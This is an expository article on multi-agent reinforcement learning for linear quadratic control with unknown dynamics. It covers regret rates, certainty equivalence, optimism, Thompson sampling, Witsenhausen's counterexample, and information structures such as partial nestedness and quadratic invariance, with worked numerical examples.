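# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with unknown linear dynamics

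## Controlling an unknown linear system, alone and with others

Multi-agent reinforcement learning with unknown linear dynamics is the study of how several decision-makers, called agents, can learn to control one system together when none of them knows in advance how it responds. Each agent observes part or all of the system and chooses its own input. In reinforcement learning, agents learn a control rule by acting, observing the results and how good they are, and adjusting. The system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and all the agents' inputs, plus random noise. None of the agents knows the weights in advance.

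*Thompson sampling for linear quadratic mean-field teams* (Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2020) gives an office building as an example. The state is the temperature of every room, and each air conditioner's heat exchange is an input. The paper also mentions robot swarms that must hold a formation and power grids that must adjust demand, where the number of agents can range from a thousand to a hundred thousand. Most of the theory for such systems builds on the single-agent case.

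### One agent that knows the system

The single-agent problem has one equation for the system:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + w(t)$$

Here the state $x$ is a list of $d_x$ numbers and the input $u$ is a list of $d_u$ numbers. The matrix $A$ determines how the current state affects the next one, $B$ determines how the input affects it, and $w$ is random noise with mean zero, drawn anew at each step. At each step the agent incurs a cost of $x'Qx + u'Ru$, where the prime turns a column into a row. With one state and one input, this is $qx^2 + ru^2$. The agent knows $Q$ and $R$, which give every nonzero state and every nonzero input a positive cost. To minimize its long-run average cost, it has to weigh the cost of letting the state drift from zero against the cost of pushing it back. Control theorists call this the linear quadratic problem, or the linear quadratic regulator.

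When the agent knows $A$ and $B$, the best rule is linear, $u = Kx$, where the matrix $K$ is the gain. Under such a rule the system becomes $x(t+1) = (A+BK)\,x(t) + w(t)$. A gain is stabilising if the state stays bounded on average. With one state and one input, this happens exactly when $a + bK$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$. In the matrix case, it happens exactly when every eigenvalue of $A+BK$ has absolute value below one.

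A constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows where the best gain comes from. Let $a = b = q = r = 1$ and let the noise have variance 1. Without control the state is a random walk and wanders off, while any gain between $-2$ and $0$ stabilises it. Write $Px^2$ for the extra future cost of starting at $x$ instead of at zero, under the best rule. The agent then picks $u$ to minimise $u^2 + P(x+u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}x$, and substituting this back leaves a cost of $\frac{P}{1+P}x^2$. Adding today's $x^2$ gives

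$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P^2 = P + 1,$$

so $P = 1.618$ and the best gain is $-0.618$. The average cost is $P$ times the noise variance, again 1.618.

With matrices, the same two steps (minimise over the input, then substitute back) produce the Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A'PA - A'PB\,(R + B'PB)^{-1}B'PA, \qquad K = -(R+B'PB)^{-1}B'PA.$$

If some stabilising gain exists, the equation has exactly one positive definite solution $P$, which a computer can find quickly. If the noise has the same variance in every direction and is uncorrelated between directions, the best average cost $J^*$ is that variance times the trace of $P$.

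### Planning with the wrong numbers

An agent that does not know $A$ and $B$ can use certainty equivalence, which means estimating them from data, solving the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact, and applying the resulting gain. In the constructed example, suppose the agent has the correct value of $b$ but the wrong value of $a$. The table gives the gain it computes and the average cost it incurs on the true system.

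| Value of $a$ used for planning | Gain | True average cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (correct) | −0.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.05 | −0.660 | 1.623 | 0.005 |
| 1.10 | −0.703 | 1.639 | 0.021 |
| 1.20 | −0.794 | 1.702 | 0.084 |
| 2.50 | −2.162 | grows without limit | unlimited |

Each doubling of the error from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by about four. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, explain this with an exact formula. For one state and one input, it is loss = (variance of the state under $K$) × $(r + b^2P)$ × (error in the gain)². In the 1.10 row, the loss is 1.096 × 2.618 × 0.0854², or 0.021. Small errors in the estimates produce proportionally small errors in the gain, so the loss grows with the square of the estimation error.

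This holds only when the estimate is close to the true value. An agent that believes $a = 2.5$ pushes back so hard that the state overshoots by more each time, and the cost grows without bound. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves a general version of the square law with explicit constants. For the constructed example, the theorem covers only estimation errors up to about 0.0017 and bounds the loss by roughly 6,700 times the squared error. The table shows a factor near 2, for errors a hundred times larger. The theorem is right that the loss grows with the squared error, but its constants are far too pessimistic to use as a design rule.

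### Regret and the square-root rate

An agent that learns while it controls pays for its mistakes along the way. Regret measures the total over a horizon of $T$ steps:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[x(t)'Qx(t) + u(t)'Ru(t)\big] - T J^*.$$

Regret is the agent's accumulated cost minus the total cost that someone who knew the system would expect from using the best gain. The agent's average cost approaches $J^*$ if regret grows more slowly than $T$, but stays above $J^*$ if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

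An agent that controls the system well can learn too little about it, which is why regret cannot be very small. Suppose that the agent in the constructed example already applies the best gain, $-0.618$. It then only observes states that follow $x(t+1) = 0.382\,x(t) + w(t)$. Both $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a = 1.309$, $b = 1.5$ produce these dynamics, since $1.309 - 0.618 \times 1.5 = 0.382$. In the second system the best gain is $-0.683$, which would lower the average cost from 1.618 to 1.596, but no amount of data collected under $-0.618$ can distinguish the two systems. *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) recalls that early work on adaptive control had this problem, because plain certainty equivalence could settle permanently on wrong estimates.

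The usual remedy is exploration noise, small random changes that the agent adds to its input so that it can measure their effect. In the example, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on top of the best gain costs an extra $2.618\,\sigma^2$ per step. Mania and colleagues balance this against what the noise buys. Over $T$ steps the exploration costs an amount proportional to $T\sigma^2$. The estimation error shrinks like $1/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$, so the loss per step, which goes with its square, is about $1/(\sigma^2 T)$, and over $T$ steps that adds up to $1/\sigma^2$. The sum

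$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2$$

is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. Running a hundred times longer therefore multiplies total regret by ten and divides the average excess cost per step by ten. The square law does real work in this argument. An earlier method by Dean and colleagues used a cautious controller whose loss bound is proportional to the error itself, and the same balancing then gives only $T^{2/3}$.

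Simchowitz and Foster showed that no scheme can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. They built neighbouring systems, like the two above, that look identical under the best gain but need different gains. An agent that controls both well must depart from the best gain often enough to tell them apart, and those departures add regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. This refuted a conjecture that regret could grow only logarithmically, which was based on simpler learning problems where the cost is also strongly curved around its minimum and logarithmic regret is possible.

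Knowing part of the system can remove the obstacle. If the agent in the example knows $b$, the observed 0.382 fixes $a$, and the system's own noise provides all the exploration it needs. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, prove expected regret of order $\log^2 T$ when only $A$ is unknown. They prove the same when only $B$ is unknown, as long as the best gain does not vanish in any input direction. When the gain nearly vanishes, the input barely moves and its effect is hard to detect. They show that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is then unavoidable, even with one state, one input and $A$ known.

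*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general criterion for candidate systems close to a known starting model. Regret stays logarithmic or bounded exactly when every change of system that is invisible under the best gain also leaves that gain unchanged to first order. Otherwise, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. The constructed example with both coefficients unknown fails this test because an invisible change moved the gain from $-0.618$ to $-0.683$. For a controller that sees only noisy outputs instead of the state, *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) gives rates from bounded to linear in $T$, depending on the family of candidate systems.

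### Three ways to choose the next gain

Certainty equivalence with exploration noise is the simplest method that reaches the square-root rate. In Simchowitz and Foster's version, the agent re-estimates the system at the end of periods that double in length. $A$ and $B$ together hold $d_x^2 + d_x d_u$ coefficients. The agent learns $d_x^2$ combinations of them from the system's own noise, with almost no added regret, and only the remaining $d_x d_u$ need deliberate exploration. With exploration noise of variance $\sigma^2$, estimation error adds regret of order $d_x d_u/\sigma^2$ and the noise itself adds $d_u T\sigma^2$. Balancing the two gives regret of order $d_u\sqrt{d_x T}$, which matches their lower bound. The method's weakness is that the agent needs a stabilising gain before it has learned anything.

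An optimistic agent keeps a set of systems consistent with the data, finds the one it could control at the lowest cost, and applies the best gain for that system. *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, 2011) used this approach to prove the first regret bound for this problem, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. The cost is low if the chosen system is close to the true one. Otherwise, the states that follow are inconsistent with the chosen system and the set shrinks, so the agent explores without adding noise.

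However, finding the system with the lowest cost is NP-hard in general, according to Kargin, Lale and colleagues (2022) in *Thompson Sampling Achieves $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*. Abeille and Lazaric (2020), in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation*, treat the choice of system as an extra input, which reduces the search to solving a short series of Riccati equations. Their method needs an accurate initial estimate of the system.

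Thompson sampling replaces the search with a random draw. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible systems, draws one, applies the best gain for it during an episode, then updates the distribution and draws again. Ouyang and colleagues proved the first $\sqrt{T}$ bound on its expected regret. In *A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems*, Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues (2021) relaxed the stability condition. Both bounds are on Bayesian regret, which is averaged over a prior distribution of systems. Kargin and colleagues bound frequentist regret, with high probability for one fixed system. Neither kind of bound implies the other, because the cost of a single step has no upper limit and a rare, very large cost can dominate an average.

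| Method | Regret bound, logarithmic factors omitted | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence with noise (Simchowitz and Foster) | $d_u\sqrt{d_x T} + d_x^2$ | A stabilising gain |
| Optimism (Abeille and Lazaric) | $(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_x T}$ | An accurate first estimate |
| Thompson sampling, Bayesian (Gagrani and colleagues, 2021) | $(d_x+d_u)\sqrt{d_x T}$ | A range of candidate systems in which the best gain for any one stabilises all the others |
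| Thompson sampling, frequentist (Kargin and colleagues) | $(d_x+d_u)^{d_x+d_u}\sqrt{T}$ | Known limits on the size and stabilisability of the system |

For ten state variables and two inputs, the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ is about 6 for certainty equivalence, about 38 for optimism and for Bayesian Thompson sampling, and about nine trillion in the last row. The last factor drops to a polynomial when $A+BK$ is invertible for the best gain $K$. These factors are upper limits from proofs and are a poor guide to typical behaviour. In Kargin and colleagues' simulations of a linearised Boeing 747, their algorithm was competitive with the alternatives that also start without a stabilising gain.

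### Several agents on one system

With $N$ agents, the input $u$ is a stack of the agents' separate inputs, and $B$ splits into one block for each of them:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B_1u_1(t) + \dots + B_N u_N(t) + w(t).$$

If one operator sees every state and sets every input in this joint system, as in the 2020 model of Gagrani and colleagues, the operator is a single agent with larger matrices. Everything above still applies, though the regret bounds grow with the number of agents. Without such an operator, three things change.

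Each agent may see only part of the state or of the inputs, so it cannot follow a rule that depends on the rest. The constructed example can be extended to two agents, with $x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + w(t)$ and cost $x^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. When both agents see the state, the best rule has each apply a gain of $-0.366$, and the average cost is 1.366. If agent 2 sees nothing, its best input is zero, which leaves agent 1 with the single-agent problem, where the gain is $-0.618$ and the average cost is 1.618. To be fair, regret has to compare the learners with a controller that works under the same limits.

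Each agent also faces a system that includes the other agents' control rules. If agent 2 applies $-0.366\,x$, agent 1 faces a system whose coefficient on $x$ is 0.634 instead of 1. If agent 2 then learns and switches to $-0.6\,x$, the coefficient becomes 0.4, although the physical system has not changed. This effect, called nonstationarity, undermines single-agent guarantees, which assume a fixed system.

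Finally, the agents' estimates can differ, and much of the difference can persist. Suppose that the true $a$ is 1 and both agents know that $b = 1$, but agent 1 believes $a = 1.1$ and agent 2 believes $a = 0.9$. Each solves the joint problem with its own estimate, so agent 1 uses the gain $-0.409$ and agent 2 uses $-0.324$. Neither sees the other's input, and each assumes that its partner uses the same gain as itself. The state is multiplied by 0.267 at each step. To estimate $a$, each agent adds twice the size of its own gain to this factor, so agent 1 gets 1.085 and agent 2 gets 0.915. Even with unlimited data under these gains, each estimate moves only slightly towards the truth, because each agent mistakes its partner's different behaviour for a property of the system.

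All this assumes that the agents share a cost, so any conflict between them comes from what they see or believe. With individual costs, each agent has its own $Q_i$ and $R_i$, and the problem becomes a game even if every agent knows the system perfectly. The natural target is an equilibrium, a set of control rules from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing its rule alone. In the two-agent example, if agent $i$'s cost is only $x^2 + u_i^2$, the symmetric equilibrium gain is $-0.355$, weaker than the shared-cost optimum of $-0.366$. When one agent uses a weaker gain, the state stays larger and the other agent has to use more control effort, which the first agent's individual cost does not include. A game can also have several equilibria with different costs, so regret depends on which one is used for comparison.

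## Writing down what each agent sees and which controller is the target

Measuring regret requires choosing a controller to compare the learners against. For one agent that sees the whole state, the Riccati equation gives this controller. For several agents, the choice depends on the information structure, which specifies which agent knows which observations and inputs, and when. It can be written as a set $I_i(t)$ for each agent $i$ and time $t$, containing everything on which the input $u_i(t)$ may depend. Under full sharing, every set contains all observations so far and all past inputs, so the agents can act as a single controller. With smaller sets, the best controller can be unknown even when everybody knows $A$ and $B$ exactly.

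### Witsenhausen's problem

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed this with two agents and two steps. The starting state $x(0)$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees it exactly and acts first. Agent 2 then sees the result through noise $v$ of variance 1, and acts last:

$$x(1) = x(0) + u_1, \qquad y = x(1) + v, \qquad x(2) = x(1) - u_2.$$

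The agents share the cost $k^2\,E[u_1^2] + E[x(2)^2]$, which penalizes agent 1's input but not agent 2's. The information structure is $I_1 = \{x(0)\}$ and $I_2 = \{y\}$. The system is linear, the random variables are normal, and the cost is quadratic. In a single-agent problem with these properties, the optimal controller is linear, and it was natural to expect the same with two agents.

Agent 2's best input is its best estimate of $x(1)$ given $y$, and the resulting cost is the average squared error of that estimate. Only agent 1's controller therefore remains to be chosen. Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, formulate this choice in terms of distributions. Agent 1 changes the distribution of $x(0)$ into a new one, and the team's total cost is the cost of that change plus agent 2's average squared error in estimating a draw from the new distribution.

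Take the standard test case, $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If agent 1 uses a linear rule that turns $x(0)$ into $a\,x(0)$, the cost is

$$(1-a)^2 + \frac{25a^2}{1+25a^2}.$$

The first term is agent 1's effort and the second is agent 2's estimation error. Two values of $a$ give the minimum total of 0.96. With $a = 0.958$, agent 1 does almost nothing and agent 2's error accounts for nearly all the cost. With $a = 0.042$, agent 1 removes almost the whole state and its effort accounts for nearly all the cost.

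Witsenhausen instead had agent 1 push every positive state to $+5$ and every negative state to $-5$. Agent 2 then only has to tell two widely separated values apart, and noise of standard deviation 1 almost never hides the difference. Agent 1's effort contributes $2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.4042$ to the cost and agent 2's error adds about 0.00002, so the total is less than half the cost of any linear rule. Agent 1's input changes the state and also lets agent 2 infer the new state. Control theorists call this second effect signalling.

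More levels do better because agent 1 can push each state to a nearer level, as long as neighbouring levels stay far enough apart for agent 2 to distinguish them. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) collects earlier numerical results and adds new ones. It counts the steps on the positive half of the line, and the negative half mirrors it.

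| Agent 1's rule ($k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One step (two levels) | 0.4043 |
| Two steps | 0.190 |
| Four slightly sloped steps | 0.166923 |
| Five slightly sloped steps | 0.166923 (lower by 0.0000003) |

The steps slope because agent 1's optimal rule is strictly increasing, as Wu and Verdú proved, so a perfectly flat step cannot be optimal. The gap to linear rules can also be much wider than in this table. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that, for suitable sequences of $k$ and $\sigma$, rules with discrete levels beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

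Agents that improve their rules in turn can also get stuck at the best linear pair of rules. When either agent uses a linear rule, the other's best reply is also linear. Neither agent can therefore improve on the best linear pair by changing its own rule alone, although a joint change would cut the cost from 0.96 to 0.17. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, wrote the condition that neither agent can improve alone as two coupled integral equations and solved them numerically. Their solutions are linear for some parameters and nonlinear for others. The condition is necessary for a joint optimum but not sufficient, since the best linear pair meets it without being optimal.

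### What is known about the optimum in 2026

For part of the parameter range the answer is now complete. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found a critical value $k_c(\sigma)$ that separates two regimes. For $\sigma \le 1/2$ it is zero. For larger $\sigma$ it is

$$k_c(\sigma) = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad\text{where } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0<q<1,$$

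and it rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. When $k \ge k_c(\sigma)$, effort is expensive enough that signalling does not pay. The unique best pair is linear, and agent 1's rule is $x(1) = \alpha\,x(0)$, with $\alpha$ the only solution between 0 and 1 of $k^2(1-\alpha) = \alpha/(1+\alpha^2\sigma^2)^2$.

When $k < k_c(\sigma)$, every optimal rule for agent 1 is nonlinear. At $\sigma = 5$ the boundary is about 1.98, so the standard case with $k = 0.2$ is well inside this region. Lu and Li show that under an optimal rule, the ratio of $x(1)$ to $x(0)$ never settles as $x(0)$ grows. It keeps moving between two different limits, much as it would for a staircase with infinitely many steps. If a rule had finitely many pieces, each built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, the ratio would have to settle, so no such rule can be exactly optimal. The theorem leaves open how close a simple rule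 can come to optimal, and numerical results suggest that a rule with a few sloped steps comes very close.

*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) proves that an optimum exists for any number of steps. When a chain of agents passes the state along, each agent in the middle must decode a noisy signal and encode it again with the same input. Allowing only linear signalling reduces the search to following a single variance from step to step, but even then a three-step example had three local minima. It is therefore hard to tell whether a numerical search has found the team's optimum.

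### Structures that remove the reason to signal

Witsenhausen's difficulty disappears if agent 2 also knows what agent 1 knew. Agent 1 can then set $u_1 = 0$, agent 2 can subtract $x(0)$ exactly, and the cost is zero. The general condition is partial nestedness, which Ho and Chu introduced in 1972. An information structure is partially nested if, whenever agent $j$'s input at time $s$ affects what agent $i$ knows at time $t$, everything in $I_j(s)$ is also in $I_i(t)$. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested because $u_1$ affects $y$ but agent 2 does not know $x(0)$.

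*Optimal Decentralized State-Feedback Control with Sparsity and Delays* (2013) restates Ho and Chu's theorem that, for linear systems with normal noise and a shared quadratic cost, partial nestedness makes the best controller unique and linear. This holds because agent $i$ can work out agent $j$'s input from agent $j$'s information and subtract its effect. What remains of $i$'s observation does not depend on what $j$ does, so $j$ cannot tell $i$ anything new by acting, and the problem reduces to one in which inputs do not influence observations. Radner had already shown that linear rules are best for such problems.

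The two-agent example $x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t) + w(t)$ is partially nested when agent 1 sees the state and agent 2 sees nothing, because agent 1 trivially knows everything agent 2 knows. If agent 2 instead receives a noisy reading of the state, the condition fails, because agent 1's inputs affect that reading and agent 2 doesn't know exactly what agent 1 sees. The extra information makes the problem harder to solve, although it cannot worsen the best achievable cost. Full sharing with a one-step delay would restore the condition, because an input takes one step to affect the state.

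For larger networks, *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) gives a test for partial nestedness that compares two directed graphs. The first shows who receives whose information, and the second shows whose inputs affect whose information. The test then adds a direct arrow to the second graph wherever a chain of arrows exists. Under the paper's assumptions, the structure is partially nested exactly when the first graph equals the extended second one.

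Quadratic invariance, which Rotkowitz and Lall introduced in 2005, answers a different question. Partial nestedness guarantees that no nonlinear rule can beat the best linear one, while quadratic invariance makes it possible to compute the best linear one. Furieri and Kamgarpour (2019), in *First Order Methods For Globally Optimal Distributed Controllers Beyond Quadratic Invariance*, give the version for a finite number of steps. Stack all observations over the whole period into one vector $y$ and all inputs into another vector $u$. Then $y = Gu + \eta$, where $G$ holds the effects of inputs on later observations and $\eta$ is what the observations would have been with no inputs. A linear controller is a matrix $K$ with $u = Ky$, and each entry that would give an agent information it does not have must be zero. Solving the two equations for $u$ gives

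$$u = \mathcal{Q}\,\eta, \qquad \mathcal{Q} = K(I - GK)^{-1} = K + KGK + KGKGK + \dots$$

The cost can have many local minima as a function of $K$, but it is quadratic and strictly convex as a function of $\mathcal{Q}$, so it has a single minimum that standard software can find. However, the zeros required of $K$ may turn into a complicated condition on $\mathcal{Q}$. Quadratic invariance means that $KGK$ has the required zeros for every allowed $K$. When it holds, $\mathcal{Q}$ has the same zeros as $K$, and the problem stays convex. Furieri and Kamgarpour also cite the converse for this finite setting, that the set of allowed $\mathcal{Q}$ is not convex if quadratic invariance fails.

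Suppose, for example, that agent 1's input affects agent 2's observations and that each agent uses only its own observations. Then $KGK$ contains the term $K_{22}G_{21}K_{11}$, through which agent 1's observations affect agent 1's input, then agent 2's observations, and then agent 2's input. Agent 2 is not allowed to use agent 1's observations, so the condition fails. The condition holds if agent 1 sends its observations to agent 2 and they arrive no later than the effect of agent 1's inputs.

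Both conditions depend on where $A$ and $B$ have zeros, since the zeros determine which agents affect which others. Learners that do not know the coefficients must still know this pattern in advance to tell whether their best controller is linear.

### How hard the general case is

Outside these structures, even modest goals can be computationally intractable in the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1985 that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis* (2013) notes that no known efficient algorithm finds the best linear controller in general. Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed that finding any stabilising controller is NP-hard when each agent uses only its own observations and the gains must stay below a given size, as *H_2-Optimal Decentralized Control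 over Posets* (2011) recalls.

These statements concern the hardest instances, and the information structure alone does not determine which instances are hard. Başar points out that the same structure can have a linear optimum under one cost and a nonlinear optimum under another. He and Bansal proved that in a family of two-step problems like Witsenhausen's, linear rules are best if the cost contains no product of the two agents' inputs. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because $(x(0)+u_1-u_2)^2$ includes the term $-2u_1u_2$.

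Partially nested problems can also be hard, and *Optimal Control for LQG Systems on Graphs* (2014) observes that no single efficient method covers all of them. Where a solution exists, it usually requires memory. In the networks studied in *On the Sample Complexity of Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021), the best controller uses a separate internal state for each of certain groups of agents, rather than a fixed gain on the states that an agent sees. Each agent updates the internal states for the groups it belongs to.

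### The common-information method

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a systematic four-step method for finding such controllers when agents share part of their observations and inputs over time.

1. Split what each agent knows into a common part, which all agents know, and a private part.
2. Imagine a coordinator who knows only the common part. The coordinator does not choose inputs. For each agent it chooses a prescription, which is a function that turns the agent's private information into an input.
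3. Solve the coordinator's problem. The coordinator is a single decision-maker who never forgets, so ordinary dynamic programming applies, working backwards from the last step.
4. Remove the coordinator. Every agent knows the common part and can therefore compute the coordinator's choice itself, pick out its own prescription and apply it to its private information.

The drawback is that the coordinator must choose functions rather than numbers. In Witsenhausen's problem, the agents share no information beyond the problem itself, so the coordinator would have to choose both agents' functions, which is the original problem. The method is most useful when the agents share enough information, or affect each other little enough, that the prescriptions take a simple form. In linear quadratic problems, this form is a common input plus a linear correction.

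### The best law for two systems that share only a cost

Asghari, Ouyang and Nayyar (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Decentralized Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems*, use the simplest case in which all of this shows. There are two systems, each with its own agent:

$$x_n(t+1) = A_n x_n(t) + B_n u_n(t) + w_n(t), \qquad n = 1, 2.$$

In this subsection $A_n$ and $B_n$ are the coefficients of system $n$ alone. Neither system affects the other, but the shared cost $x'Qx + u'Ru$ can contain products of the two states or of the two inputs. Agent $n$ sees its own state exactly. Both agents know the starting states, and a communication link may send agent 1's state to agent 2 at every step. The structure is partially nested with or without the link, so the best rule is linear. For known coefficients, the law is

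$$u_n(t) = K_n\begin{bmatrix}\hat x_1(t)\\ \hat x_2(t)\end{bmatrix} + \tilde K_n\big(x_n(t) - \hat x_n(t)\big).$$

Here $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ form the common estimate of the joint state, which both agents can compute from the information they share. Both agents can therefore predict the first term. The difference $x_n - \hat x_n$ is the error in the common estimate of agent $n$'s state, and $\tilde K_n$ is the gain that corrects for it.

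The estimate starts at the true state, $\hat x_n(0) = x_n(0)$, and then follows one of two rules:

$$\hat x_n(t+1) = \begin{cases} x_n(t+1) & \text{if agent } n \text{ sends its state,}\\[4pt] A_n\hat x_n(t) + B_nK_n\begin{bmatrix}\hat x_1(t)\\ \hat x_2(t)\end{bmatrix} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

With communication, the estimate is the state, and agent $n$'s correction is always zero. Without communication, both agents move the estimate forward using the known coefficients and the predictable part of the input. They leave out the private correction and the noise because both terms have mean zero and the other agent knows neither.

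The gains come from two kinds of Riccati equation. To see why, subtract the second rule from the true dynamics. The difference $e_n = x_n - \hat x_n$ follows

$$e_n(t+1) = (A_n + B_n\tilde K_n)\,e_n(t) + w_n(t),$$

so it depends only on system $n$'s own noise. The two differences are independent of each other and of the common estimate, and every product between them averages to zero in the cost. The problem therefore splits. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the rows of the gain for the joint system with the full $Q$ and $R$, as if one operator saw everything. Each $\tilde K_n$ is the gain for system $n$ alone, with only its own blocks of $Q$ and $R$.

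If neither agent communicates, the common estimate receives no noise after the start and shrinks to zero. In the long run, each agent then controls its own system as if the other did not exist, and the products in the cost do not affect either agent's actions.

This constructed example gives numerical values for the three possible patterns. Every $A_n$ and $B_n$ equals 1, each noise has variance 1, and the cost is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 1.8\,x_1x_2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$. The cost mostly penalises the sum of the two states, as when two machines must together meet a fixed total. The joint gains are $K_1 = (-0.497, -0.227)$ and $K_2 = (-0.227, -0.497)$, and both private gains are $-0.618$, the single-agent gain from before.

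| Who sees what | Best average cost |
|---|---|
| Both agents see both states | 2.994 |
| Agent 2 also sees agent 1's state | 3.115 |
| Each agent sees only its own state | 3.236 |

In one step of the middle case with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $\hat x_2 = 0$, agent 1 applies $-0.497 \times 2 = -0.994$. Agent 2 applies $-0.227 \times 2 = -0.454$ to help offset agent 1's state, and $-0.618 \times 1$ to correct its own. Both agents then set $\hat x_2$ to $-0.454$. Agent 1 can do this without seeing system 2 because it knows what agent 2 would do in response to $x_1$. Agent 2 must also do this, even though it sees $x_2$ exactly, because agent 1's next input depends on the estimate.

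This requires both agents to use the same coefficients. If they estimate $A_2$ and $B_2$ separately, they compute different values of the common estimate $\hat x_2$. Learning algorithms built on this law have to solve this problem.

### Choosing the comparison controller

For any fixed information structure there are at least three reasonable targets: the best rule of any kind, the best linear rule with memory, and the best fixed gain with prescribed zeros, in which each input is a constant matrix times the states or outputs that the agent currently sees. Each is a special case of the one before, so their average costs satisfy

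$$J_{\text{any}} \le J_{\text{linear}} \le J_{\text{fixed}}.$$

If the target's per-step cost changes, regret over $T$ steps changes by exactly $T$ times that amount. So regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ against a weak target can grow linearly in $T$ against a stronger one.

In the middle case of the example, the structure is partially nested, so the first two targets coincide, with a cost of 3.115. The best fixed gain, which cannot use $\hat x_2$, is $u_1 = -0.475\,x_1$ and $u_2 = -0.226\,x_1 - 0.618\,x_2$, with a cost of 3.126. The difference of about 0.011 per step adds up to about 107 over 10,000 steps, which is close to $\sqrt T = 100$ and hard to notice in a simulation. Over a million steps it adds up to about 10,700, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

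The gap can also be large. If two agents faced a new instance of Witsenhausen's problem in every round, with $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$, learners that settled on the best linear pair would have zero regret per round against linear rules but 0.793 against the five-step rule. Learners that found the two-level rule would have a regret of $-0.556$ per round against the best linear pair and 0.237 against the five-step rule.

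A fixed gain is easy to run, but the best one is hard to compute. Requiring today's input to ignore earlier observations forces entries of $K$ to be zero, and this pattern of zeros generally violates quadratic invariance, because an earlier observation affects an earlier input, which affects today's observation. Furieri and Kamgarpour note that the set of stabilising gains with prescribed zeros can even be disconnected, which matters for methods that adjust gains step by step. When the structure is partially nested or quadratically invariant, the best linear rule with memory is often the better target because it can be computed. Under partial nestedness, no other rule does better. Asghari and colleagues accordingly measure regret against the best rule of any kind under the agents' own communication pattern.

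Without such a structure, $J_{\text{any}}$ may be unknown, and regret against it can only be bracketed. Zhu and Başar get a lower limit on $J_{\text{any}}$ by giving later agents all the earlier agents' observations, and an upper limit from the best linear signalling. In Witsenhausen's original problem, the lower limit is zero, which is trivial because no cost is negative. *An approximate solution to the decentralized two-controller infinite-horizon scalar LQG problem* (2013) instead compares costs up to a constant factor, for two controllers acting on one state indefinitely. This helps in choosing a good type of rule, but it can't prove that regret grows more slowly than $T$, because a learner whose average cost stays at twice the optimum could also be within the constant factor.

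## Testing whether the agents can learn without communicating

Asghari and colleagues asked whether agents that share a cost but exchange no messages can learn. In their model of two separate systems, each agent sees only its own state. They prove that if neither agent knows the coefficients of either system, no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than $T$ on every instance. The same holds if only one system is unknown. They conclude that learning is not possible without communication, but the proof supports a narrower conclusion because the worst-case system it uses changes with the length of the run.

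### The example in the proof

The proof needs only one small family of systems:

$$x_1(t+1) = u_1(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = a\,x_2(t), \qquad x_1(0) = x_2(0) = 1,$$

with cost $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (u_1 - 0.5\,u_2)^2$ and no noise. Both agents know everything except $a$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. Agent 1 sets its own next state directly. Agent 2 cannot influence any state, and its input matters only through the cost.

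If both agents know $a$, they can apply $u_1(t) = a^{t+1}$ and $u_2(t) = 2a^{t+1}$. The two states then stay equal and both squares are zero at every step, so the best average cost is zero. Regret in this example therefore equals the total cost.

If the agents do not know $a$, agent 2 learns it after one step, since $x_2(1) = a$. Agent 1 never learns it, because it observes only $x_1$, which is its own previous input, and agent 2 cannot send it the value. Agent 1's inputs are therefore a sequence it could have written down before the start, whatever rule it uses.

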